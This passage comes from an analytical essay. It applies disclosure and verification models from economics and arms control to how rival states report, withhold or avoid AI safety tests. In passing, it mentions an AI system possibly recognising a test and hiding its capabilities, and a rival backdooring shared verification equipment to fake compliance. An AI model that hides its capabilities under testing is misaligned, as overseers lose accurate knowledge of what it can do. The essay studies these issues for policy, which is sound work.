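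A government bears the consequences of its own AI systems, so it is unlikely to care only about what B believes. The general model lets the agent put some weight on the true outcome. With the numbers above, A would stick to the cautious method if the true score made up at least a fifth of what it cared about. The temptation to gamble should be strongest where A's leaders expect a failure to do little harm at home, or expect to be out of office by the time it happens.

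Outsiders who can expose failures reduce the temptation to take too much risk. Ben-Porath and colleagues add a challenger, such as an opposition politician, who wants the observer to think badly of the project and may also obtain proof. The agent still takes too much risk if it is more likely than the challenger to have proof, becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have it, and chooses the best project if the two are equally likely. For A, the challenger could be a whistleblower or a hostile third state. Too much caution can do harm even in AI safety, because in this model it means choosing a method with a worse average score because its results are more predictable.

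### A reputation for saying nothing

A government that reports repeatedly has to consider how each report will affect B's interpretation of its later silences. If A promptly publishes every good result, B learns that A tests a lot and becomes more suspicious when A says nothing. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows that informed senders may therefore hide good news along with the bad, or hide some good news and disclose some bad. Either strategy makes receivers less sceptical of the sender's silence. Grubb applies the idea to Google's decision not to give analysts quarterly earnings guidance, and to Tony Blair's refusal to discuss his son's vaccinations during the British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

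A rough calculation shows what this could be worth to A. Suppose A has a score of 0.6. If it publishes, B will conclude that A tests nearly everything and will put p at 0.99 from then on. If it keeps quiet, B will leave p at 0.5. Silence costs A about 0.19 now, the difference between 0.6 and 0.41. In each later round in which A holds a result, it gains about 0.08 on average, because with a bad score it can fall back on 0.41 instead of 0.09. After three such rounds the silence has paid for itself. (This ignores the possibility that B sees through the plan, which would make it less profitable.)

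Governments often refuse to confirm or deny certain facts, for instance about nuclear weapons or intelligence operations, and this policy works by the same logic. If A denied having a deception problem whenever it had none, refusing to comment would amount to a confession. But if A always refuses, B learns nothing from the refusal. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, B's estimate of the probability of a problem would stay at 30% if A omitted the tests whether or not there was a problem.

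A will find it hard to keep quiet when the news is good, because its leaders may want to reassure allies or voters and its companies will want to advertise their test scores. Even one denial does lasting damage, because B will then ask why A doesn't deny the next rumour. A consistent policy of silence is easier to maintain for military systems, where officials control what is released, than for commercial ones. B can check whether A adopted the policy before it could have had any results, and whether A also kept quiet about results that later leaks showed to be good. A refusal to comment that begins just after rumours of a failed test deserves much less benefit of the doubt.

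Some senders may instead prefer to be known as forthcoming. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes a model by Dye and Anne Beyer of managers who want this reputation, although it can be a "double-edged sword". Smith cites the same model to explain why managers sometimes volunteer bad news. A state that wants other governments to believe its good results could have a similar reason to publish some bad ones.

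### What could reveal A's tests

B can give A a stronger reason to disclose its results by finding out which tests A ran. A register would show this if A's testers had to enter each test before running it, and a treaty could require one. If the register listed ten tests and A reported three passes, B would see that seven results were missing and could assume they were failures. If A had nine passes and one failure, it would then do better to publish all ten results. But A could run the tests in secret first and register only those it expected to pass, so B would also need some way to detect unregistered testing.

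The budget and staff of A's AI safety institute give a rougher indication. An uplift study needs human participants and takes time, so a small institute can't run many and has few results to choose from. Automated question sets are so cheap that B can infer little from the budget about how many A has run. A published mandate may be more useful. If A has announced that its institute will test every new system for deception, A will struggle to persuade B a year later that it has no results.

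Partial information of this kind increases disclosure only modestly. If seeing A's budget raised B's p from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoff would fall only from 0.41 to 0.33, and A would still hide a third of its results. A discloses most of its bad results only if B is nearly certain that a result exists, but a very high p could lead A not to run the test at all.

Intelligence can sometimes provide that certainty. Suppose A believes that B puts p at 0.5, but B's spies have learned that the test took place. A stays silent if its score is below 0.41. When it does, B knows that A is hiding a result and estimates the score at 0.21, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.41. If B tells A what it knows, p becomes 1 for both of them, and unraveling should lead A to disclose its exact score. But B may then lose its source and the chance to learn about A's next test.

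## When a state chooses not to test

So far A has held a result with some fixed probability p. In reality A decides whether to run a test, and it may decline so that it has no result to report or hide. A treaty that obliges A to publish its results could encourage this strategic ignorance. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that sellers who can test their own products will fail to test and disclose only when the law requires disclosure, a result Matthews and Postlewaite call paradoxical.

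A duty to disclose makes a claim of ignorance believable. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that when firms must reveal what they know, consumers conclude that a silent firm knows nothing and treat its product as average. Under voluntary disclosure, they suspect that it is hiding something.

### What a duty does in the running example

Suppose A has to pay a cost k to learn its safety score x, and B can't see whether it has paid. (The letter c already stands for B's concession, and k is in the same units.)

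In the first case, A has a duty to publish every result, and B trusts A to obey it. If A tests, it gets x, which averages 1/2, minus k. If it doesn't test, B infers that A has no result and concedes 1/2. Testing therefore leaves A worse off by k on average, so A won't test if k is above zero. A government that dislikes risk wouldn't test even if k were zero.

Without the duty, A's choice depends on what B expects. If B assumes that A has tested, unraveling makes silence worth 0. Testing brings A 1/2 on average, so A tests whenever k is below 1/2. If B assumes that A has not tested, silence is worth 1/2. A could test in secret, publish its score if it is above 1/2 and hide it otherwise. A would gain nothing half the time and an average of 1/4 the other half, so testing is worth only 1/8.

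| Cost of the test, k | With a duty to disclose | Without a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | A doesn't test | A tests |
| Between 1/8 and 1/2 | A doesn't test | A does whichever B expects |
| Above 1/2 | A doesn't test | A doesn't test |

In the middle row both patterns are equilibria, with a tipping point between them. Suppose k is 2/9, or about 0.22. If B puts the chance that A has tested at 75%, silence is worth 1/3, as in the earlier calculation for p = 0.75. Testing then gains A (1 − 1/3)²/2 = 2/9, which equals k, so A is indifferent. A will test if B's estimate is above 75% and won't test if it is below.

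In *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, Pavan and Tirole (2023) find similar behaviour among parties preparing a contract and call it expectation conformity. When only one party can gather information and several equilibria exist, that party is best off in the equilibrium where it gathers least. The same is true of A, which gets 1/2 − k if B expects a test and 1/2 if B doesn't. So A has a reason to look like a country that tests very little. B has a reason to treat A's testing as routine, because it learns the exact value of x if A tests, whereas without a test its estimate of 1/2 is off by 1/4 on average.

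### Why a duty need not stop all testing

The example is more extreme than most real cases because the test does nothing except reveal x. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces testing but doesn't end it. Firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so a result is worth something to them even if they must publish it. A result is worth more without a duty, partly because a firm can hide a bad one and partly because a firm with no result comes under suspicion. Without a duty, therefore, more firms test and more good results come out, but bad results stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they acknowledge that they found no simple condition for telling which is.

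Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, takes a less favourable view of voluntary disclosure, which in his model makes people spend too much on information. Something similar happens in the running example when k = 0.4. If B expects A to test, A spends 0.4 only to avoid suspicion. Shavell concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they know, but that buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, or they won't look for socially useful information. A seller who finds oil under her field can charge more by disclosing it, but a buyer who had to disclose the oil would pay more for the field, and so would have less reason to look for it.

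A is like the seller if good results earn it concessions from B. It is more like the buyer if B would use the results to demand harsher terms, as in the earlier example of a proposal that A can veto. In that case, a duty to disclose is more likely to discourage useful tests.

Advance knowledge also limits how far a duty can protect states without test results. Suppose A can already tell from its system's everyday behaviour whether x is above or below 1/2, but can't prove it. If nobody tested, B would concede 1/2. If A knows x is above 1/2, it expects 3/4 from a test, so it will test if k is below 1/4, even under the duty. B then concludes that x is below 1/2 for any untested system and concedes only 1/4. If A knows x is below 1/2, it still doesn't test, since a test would cost k and bring it 1/4 on average, the same as it gets without one. The duty therefore gives B test results for the better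 half of systems and a rough but fair estimate of the rest.

Polinsky and Shavell mention this inference in a footnote. A duty to disclose gives the ideal outcome when owners and buyers start out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that such a duty no longer does so when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure is then more efficient under certain conditions.

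### Tests that the rival can see

If B could see whether A had tested, A would lose its reason to pay for a test. B would concede 1/2 if A hadn't tested and x if it had, and x averages 1/2. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) makes this point about a seller of an asset. If buyers can observe the choice of test, the seller prefers to avoid any test that costs money. If they can't, the seller tests even at a cost, although it gains nothing on average.

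The pressure to test is much weaker when tests often fail to give a clear answer, since silence is then less suspicious. In the running example, without a duty, the highest cost that A would pay falls quickly:

| Chance that the test gives a clear result | Highest cost A would pay if B expects a test | Highest cost if B expects none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
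| 50% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Tests of deception are hard to interpret, so B's suspicion alone probably won't make A pay for an expensive one that may well be inconclusive.

The analysis changes again if A cares whether its system is safe. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a company that can test a product for free and a regulator that can withdraw it. Both want an unsafe product withdrawn, but the regulator demands stronger evidence of safety. Between two states, the equivalent decision could be whether B admits A's systems to its market.

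Suppose 80 out of 100 such systems are safe. B admits a system if it is at least 75% likely to be safe, while A would be content with 40%. A test proves 60 of the safe systems safe and 10 of the unsafe ones unsafe. It gives no clear answer on the other 30, of which 20 are safe. (The numbers are invented.)

If B sees every test, A is better off not testing. B admits untested systems because 80% of them are safe, but it would reject the 30 with unclear results because only 67% of those are. Testing would therefore keep out 20 unsafe systems and 20 safe ones, and A's standard is low enough that it would rather have all 40 admitted. So A doesn't test, and B admits all 100 systems, including the 20 unsafe ones. If A can test in secret, it runs the tests and tells B only about the 10 systems it has proved unsafe. B can then admit the other 90, since 80 of them are safe, and both governments are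 better off.

The comparison reverses if A's and B's standards are closer. If A's standard were 60%, it would test even with B watching. B would then keep out all 20 unsafe systems. It would also lose 20 safe ones, but its standard is high enough to make that worthwhile. Herresthal predicts that registers of drug trials improve decisions when company and regulator nearly agree, and harm both when they disagree widely. The test register suggested earlier would carry the same risk, because it would make A's testing visible.

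Secrecy helps B here only under fairly demanding conditions. B must already lean towards admitting the systems and be willing to treat A's silence as a recommendation, and A must care about the truth. Herresthal notes that an agent who wanted approval regardless of safety would not test in this situation, either in secret or in the open. In her model, the regulator often does best if it sees the company's records only some of the time. With the numbers above, A would still test if B had up to a 50% chance of seeing everything.

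### Would a government stay ignorant of a danger at home?

A government seems less likely than the firms in these models to choose strategic ignorance. If A's system could help a terrorist make a pathogen, A's own citizens are in danger, and A can't fix the safeguards without knowing that they fail.

To include this in the running example, let b be what A gains from knowing x, apart from anything B does in response. Then only k − b matters to A. If b is larger than k, A tests even under a duty to disclose, and publishes the result if it obeys that duty. For the worst dangers at home, b is probably far larger than the cost of a test, so the objection is strong there.

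But a test result is useful to A only if A might act on it. A government that would deploy the system anyway, because it fears falling behind, gains little from learning that the system is unsafe. A also gains little from learning of a danger that falls mainly on other countries, or one it doesn't know how to fix. The people who decide whether to test may also have different interests from the country as a whole. A minister who orders a test may have to answer for the result, and it is easier to defend failing to foresee a disaster than ignoring a warning.

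A can also learn the result and claim that it hasn't. If the treaty covers A's AI safety institute, an intelligence agency could run the test, and the institute could truthfully report that it has no result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm holds information. They justify this by the state's power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which B does not have over A.

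If B therefore doubts that A obeys the duty, it won't believe A's claims of ignorance, and suspicion can push A to test, as it would without a duty. So a duty that B can't police discourages testing less than the theory suggests, though it also does less to reveal bad results. Penalties for concealment don't solve the problem by themselves. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller under a duty can escape liability by disclosing what it learns or by not acquiring the information.

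A's government can stay ignorant more comfortably by leaving the tests to companies, because its officials can then truthfully deny knowing the results as long as they don't ask for them. B could insist that the duty cover results held by anyone under A's jurisdiction, but that would give the companies a reason not to test.

Legal liability could still create a reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were. Customers know they will be compensated, and firms still want to know the risks so they can set prices. This is less reassuring for AI, because no company could pay for a major catastrophe and B's citizens might be unable to collect damages from a company in A.

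A duty to disclose does less harm when it covers information that A would have received anyway. Pavan and Tirole find that mandatory disclosure is always best for information a party receives without effort, but is justified only under strong conditions for information the party has to seek out. Accidents and misuse that a developer learns about through ordinary use are closer to the first kind, so A and B could require reports of those with less fear of discouraging tests.

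Pavan and Tirole also identify a problem that arises after signing. A party that learns something new may keep it quiet if it can't prove that it didn't know before. If A found a serious flaw a month after signing an agreement with B, it might fear that reporting the flaw would look like admitting it had hidden it earlier.

### Weak tests and narrow tests

A government that doesn't want to look negligent can run a test that is unlikely to find anything. It then has a result to publish and can still truthfully say that it knows of no problem. This gives the government much of the benefit of ignorance, and another state will find a weak test harder to criticise than a refusal to test.

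The theory gives A a reason to choose easy tests even if it expects B to realize they are easy. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the seller picks the test in secret, and buyers learn which one only if the seller reports a result. A simple pass/fail test serves the seller as well as a detailed one, so the seller will prefer it if it is cheaper or more reliable. The seller sets the pass mark at the value buyers assign when no result is reported, because any score above that is worth reporting and including scores below it would lower the value of a pass.

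In the running example, if the test gives a clear result half the time, A sets the pass mark at 0.41, although a mark of about 0.62 would make B's estimates most accurate. If the test gives a clear result 99% of the time, A lowers the mark to 0.09, which 91% of systems would pass, while the best mark for B is about 0.5. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make the tests more informative by imposing a minimum standard. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, also finds that senders choose pass/fail tests when testing is unreliable. In his model, greater reliability can raise or lower the pass mark, depending on whether the sender acquires the evidence openly or covertly.

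If B knows the pass mark, it can discount a pass on an easy test. With a mark of 0.09, a pass raises B's estimate only from 0.50 to about 0.55. An easy test is more likely to mislead B when B can't judge how easy it was.

Weak tests don't fully answer the objection about dangers at home, though. A government that badly needs to know about those dangers learns no more from a weak test than from none. It would have to run a serious test in secret and publish the weak one, and it would then be hiding what it knows rather than staying ignorant. Narrow tests fit A's interests better. A could test thoroughly for dangers to its own population and not at all for those that mainly threaten B, such as the system's usefulness for attacking foreign networks.

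A treaty duty to run certain tests would make it harder for a state to avoid testing, but such duties can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test whether the brakes work for a 150-pound rider, but not whether they work for a heavier one or how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

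## When a safety result also reveals military capability

So far A has been able to prove a result without losing anything. But with a military system, or a commercial one that A's armed forces also use, B may learn from the proof what the system can do and where it fails. A may then withhold even a fairly good result, because the larger concession would not make up for what B learned.

### The cost of proving a result

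*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) surveys research on costly disclosure, including Verrecchia's 1983 paper. In the basic model, a firm has private news about demand for its product. Good news would raise the share price, but competitors would read it too, so publishing costs the firm a fixed amount. The firm publishes news above some threshold and withholds the rest, even though investors know this.

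In the running example, let d be what A loses by proving its score, in the same units as B's concession. An A that discloses gets x − d. As before, silence is worth half the cutoff x\*, and an A at the cutoff must be indifferent:

x\* − d = x\*/2, so x\* = 2d

If d is 0.1, A hides the lowest fifth of scores. With a score of 0.15, A would get 0.05 by proving it, after subtracting d, but gets 0.1 by staying silent.

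| Cost of proof, d | A stays silent below | Value of silence | Chance that a silent A has a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |

A serious problem is again a score below 0.3, so B initially puts the chance of one at 30%. When disclosure does A little harm (d is low), A's silence strongly suggests a serious problem. When d reaches 0.5, A never discloses, so B learns nothing from its silence and its estimate stays at 30%. B always knows that A has a result, unlike in Dye's model.

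The option to disclose now makes A worse off on average. When d is 0.1, A's average payoff is 0.42, compared with 0.5 if it could never report. A would therefore gain by committing to silence before seeing any results. Verrecchia makes a similar point about firms, which often do worse when managers decide whether to disclose after seeing the news than when they set a policy beforehand.

A better-informed B may also see fewer disclosures. Suppose B already knows that x lies between 0.5 and 1. With d at 0.1, A hides any score below 0.7. That is 40% of the possible scores instead of 20%, because B has less to learn from a proof. Verrecchia's model generally gives the same result, but he notes that other researchers have defended models with the opposite prediction.

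Disclosure may also do less harm to the discloser as time passes, which Verrecchia offers as a reason why firms delay news instead of withholding it. AI systems go out of date quickly, so A might be quite willing to publish thorough tests of a system that its armed forces no longer use, which would give B good information about the systems that matter least.

### Unsafe or strong?

A state may still reveal every score even if revealing a higher score does it more harm. In another of Verrecchia's models, a competitor expands production when it hears that demand is high, so better news costs the firm more to reveal. The firm still reveals everything, because withheld news would be unmistakably bad. In the running example, A also reveals every score if it loses 30% of the score by proving it, because the cutoff must satisfy 0.7x\* = x\*/2, which is possible only at zero.

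Silence is much harder to interpret when the harm from disclosure depends on something B can't see. A test may show that A's system can break into foreign networks, which is both a danger and a weapon. If A publishes the details, B learns what to defend against. Publishing a reassuring result can also hurt A, because B learns that A has no such weapon.

Suppose A's system is militarily sensitive in one case out of four, whatever its safety score. Proof then costs A 0.4, and otherwise it is free. If silence is worth v, an A with an ordinary system hides scores below v, and an A with a sensitive one hides scores below v + 0.4. B's estimate of a silent A must equal the average hidden score. If q is the share of sensitive systems, this gives

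v = [(1 − q)v²/2 + q(v + d)²/2] / [(1 − q)v + q(v + d)]

which simplifies to v = d√q, or 0.2 with these numbers.

In 100 such cases, A stays silent about 15 of the 75 ordinary systems, with scores below 0.2, and about 15 of the 25 sensitive ones, with scores up to 0.6. Silence therefore raises B's estimate of the chance that A's system is sensitive from 25% to 50%, and its estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 30% to 75%. B might respond to an unsafe system by offering help or proposing joint limits, and to a militarily important one by speeding up its own programme, but it can't tell which it faces. If A stays silent about a sensitive system with a score of 0.55, it gets a concession of only 0.2.

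Bucknall and colleagues describe other ways safety work can reveal useful information. Some methods that make a system safer also make it more useful, so if A explains how it fixed a failed test, it may help B build a better product. A study of how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to A's power grid or telephone network may have to describe the weak points in that network.

### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

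A could offer to let B check its systems, but B might use the access to prepare for a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this as a bargaining game between a state that may arm (here, A) and a state that may monitor it.

In each round, B either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If A accepts, it can then secretly start to arm, which costs money and may fail. B finds out at once if the effort succeeds. B may also detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if A is open. Openness also improves B's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors learn about more than whether A is arming.

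Without an agreement, A arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that A stays closed entirely to protect its position in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming, because B already expects it. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that they would find something forbidden.

An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and B can use part of that saving to reward A for complying. Let S be the saving and G what A would gain from new arms, compared with being caught. Let m be the cost of trying, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given round, and τ the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future rounds, A complies if

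[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − m

The left side is the reward A risks losing, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is what A expects to gain by cheating. The transparency requirement is the minimum share of failed attempts that B must detect in the round when they happen. If S = 10, G = 40, m = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 22%. If G were 80, it would be 67%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes S and G are fixed.

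The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. The more B can see, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point B would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A foresees this and won't allow that much monitoring. If the maximum in the example were 50%, an agreement could work when the minimum was 22% but not when it was 67%.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the ceiling on monitoring, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because A could allow more monitoring. So they do not accept that fear of cheating alone explains why arms control is rare.

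In an AI safety agreement, the minimum would depend on how closely B had to look to know that A had reported every required test. The model doesn't fit exactly, because Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the monitored state, since a state would already have published whatever helps it. That assumption is close to the unraveling argument, and it excludes the case where A has a good safety result that it can prove only by letting inspectors in. In that case, A would have an extra reason to let them in.

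### What negotiators were afraid to show

The naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships between the world wars without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Governments also discussed limits on air and land forces, but factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and conscription let a country expand its army fast. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to accept them.

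Britain was hiding weakness. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would find some stocks of war material dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. A state with a poor AI programme could refuse inspections for the same reasons, so B shouldn't assume that a refusal hides an impressive capability.

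The same tradeoff arose in Cold War arms control. According to a 1951 CIA report, more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to conceal weapons but would disclose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after agreeing on narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman also find the tradeoff in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war.

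These cases show that officials worried about the tradeoff in very different periods, but they don't show how often it decided the outcome. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors will spy. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own military had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that the danger to security was small. B can't easily tell whether A is withholding information to protect a military secret or to avoid embarrassment, and A's leaders may have the same trouble judging their own generals' objections.

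### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to get closer when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see other sensitive information.

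| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Space technology moved into this corner in the 1970s, when the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite. American officials later judged that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would need inspections that would reveal too much.

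Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about one of the main Cold War cases. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but couldn't tell space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and launch pads. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better intelligence will help B less than a visible difference between A's military and civilian systems would.

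They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and regard the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and AI will be present in many other weapons and products. This forecast goes beyond their data, which cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they largely describe AI as a technology of that kind.

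Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't verify limits on a capability, they should try to regulate behaviour, whose effects others can observe. That would favour safety reports on accidents and misuse over reports on what a system could do. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the harm has occurred.

### Better monitoring, better spying

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides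 also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

Daley uses the case to think about an agreement in which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a certain size. He considers such an agreement more promising than Vaynman and Volpe's forecast would suggest, because large data centres use a lot of power and are fairly easy to see. A safety test is probably much harder for outsiders to notice, so B would depend more on A's cooperation to learn about it.

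Daley warns that the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal secrets about permitted ones. B might use a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable A's computers are. It could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. B can also store the data, so A has to consider what B's future AI systems might find in it.

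A technical advance can therefore make agreement harder. If B becomes better at analysing data, A will hand over less. B is then less sure that A is complying, and opponents of the agreement in B's government use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which gives A more reason to fear spying. Daley illustrates such demands with the argument over whether a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a test ban could assume the geology and engineering that made it look easiest. A government can make a similar argument about any AI test by claiming that the system might have recognised the test and hidden what it can do.

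### Separating the answer from the secret

The INF negotiators partly solved this problem by agreeing on a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe a comparable rule in the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

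Daley calls for "filterability" in AI monitoring. The system should keep evidence of compliance apart from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they aren't supposed to see. The inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

In the running example, suppose that a full proof costs A 0.3, so A stays silent below 0.6. An agreed device now tests every system and reports only whether x is above 0.6, at no cost to A. If a system passes, B gives A 0.8, the midpoint of the range from 0.6 to 1. B need not assume the worst, because the range was set by treaty rather than by A. Even an A with a perfect score would get only 0.7 after the cost of a full proof, so no A adds one. Every A that passes is better off than before, and every A that fails gets 0.3, the same as from silence.

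B's estimate of a passing system is now less accurate, off by 0.1 on average. B also loses any military information it used to get from full proofs, so it may ask for more detail than it needs to judge safety. But if B can ask today whether x is above 0.6 and next month whether it is above 0.7, it will gradually learn the exact score. Daley therefore wants engineers to test how much a system leaks under repeated queries and when its answers are combined with other data.

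Nobody has shown that this can work against a determined state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls filterability for AI data centres a conjecture. Bucknall and colleagues add that if rivals build the equipment together, one might insert a backdoor to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

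A neutral inspector who reports only whether A has complied could do the same job as a device. Coe and Vaynman point out that both states would have to trust the inspector to report violations and to keep B's spies out. States can also start with information that isn't secret. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without exposing the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared safety procedures and verification research than on testing.

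### When the rival learns how close the race is

Even a perfectly honest report can make a technology race more dangerous if it reveals how far ahead A is. Suppose B is behind A by either one month or twelve, and considers the two equally likely. B could save three months by skipping its own safety tests, at a risk of accidents that it values at 30. Overtaking A is worth 50 to B, and A keeps testing whatever happens. (The numbers are again invented.)

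If B doesn't know the gap, skipping the tests gives it a 50% chance of overtaking A, worth 25, so it keeps testing. If A's report reveals that the gap is one month, B skips the tests because doing so guarantees that it overtakes A. But if overtaking A were worth 80, B would skip the tests when it didn't know the gap, since half of 80 is more than 30. A report that revealed a twelve-month gap would then lead B to resume testing. The same information can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on how much the states think they would gain by winning.

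The leader and the follower also value disclosure differently. Daley argues that two rivals may both want early warning of each other's progress if neither expects a small lead to last. If a state believes its lead could become permanent and decisive, it has little reason to give warning, though its rival would still want it. We should therefore expect a state to disclose least about its most powerful systems when it thinks it is about to win.

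### Disclosure on condition that the other side discloses

A can offer to reveal its results on the condition that B reveals its own. Suppose that each state loses 0.3 by revealing its results and gains 0.4 by seeing the other's. Neither will publish alone, since it would lose 0.3 and gain nothing. If they exchange results, each has a net gain of 0.1.

The two states have to exchange results simultaneously, or the one that receives first may withhold its own. They could release their results in small batches, so that neither ever has much to gain by stopping, or deposit them with a system that releases both sets or neither. Each state would also need to check that the other had handed over real results of the agreed kind.

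If A's results are more sensitive and it loses 0.45 by revealing them, a straight exchange leaves it worse off by 0.05. B gains 0.1, so it could offer a further concession and still benefit. Insisting on identical disclosures could therefore prevent an exchange that would help both sides.

Conditional disclosure protects A from getting nothing in return, but B can still use what it learns to prepare for a conflict. Coe and Vaynman's ceiling on monitoring still applies, and exchanging pass/fail results is more likely to stay below it than exchanging full test records.

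B should also examine the terms of an offer. If A has a bad result, it can appear open by proposing an exchange that it expects B to reject, such as one covering B's most secret military systems. An offer is more convincing if it covers tests that B could reveal without much risk to its security. If B rejects that offer, A faces the same problem B faced earlier, because B may be hiding either an unsafe system or a strong one.

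## Claims that cannot be checked, and the chance of later exposure

So far A could stay silent but couldn't lie. But much of what governments say about their AI is cheap talk when they say it. Suppose A announces "our systems passed our tests" and shows no results. In the running example, B should ignore this, because A wants the largest possible concession whatever its score. If the announcement raised B's estimate of the score at all, A would make it with any score.

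B can believe somewhat more when the two sides' interests are closer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the receiver does better as their preferences become more alike.

### How much a bare statement can tell

Suppose B is deciding how much access to its economy to give A's systems, and its preferred level is x. A prefers a slightly higher level, x + h, but nothing beyond that, because a serious accident in B would hurt A too. The gap h measures how far apart their interests are.

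A can say "passed" or "has problems". If A says "passed" whenever x is above a cutoff x\*, B allows (1 + x\*)/2 when it hears "passed" and x\*/2 when it hears "has problems". An A at the cutoff must be indifferent, so its ideal level has to lie halfway between the two:

x\* + h = (2x\* + 1)/4, so x\* = 1/2 − 2h

If h is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and "passed" means only that the system isn't among the worst 30%. B can't insist on a stricter meaning, because if B took "passed" to mean a score above 0.5, A would also say "passed" with a score of 0.45.

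| Gap h | Most ranges A can credibly distinguish | Width of the lowest range | Width of the highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The highest range is always the widest, so B learns more from an admission of serious problems than from a reassurance. These are also the best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which B ignores what A says.

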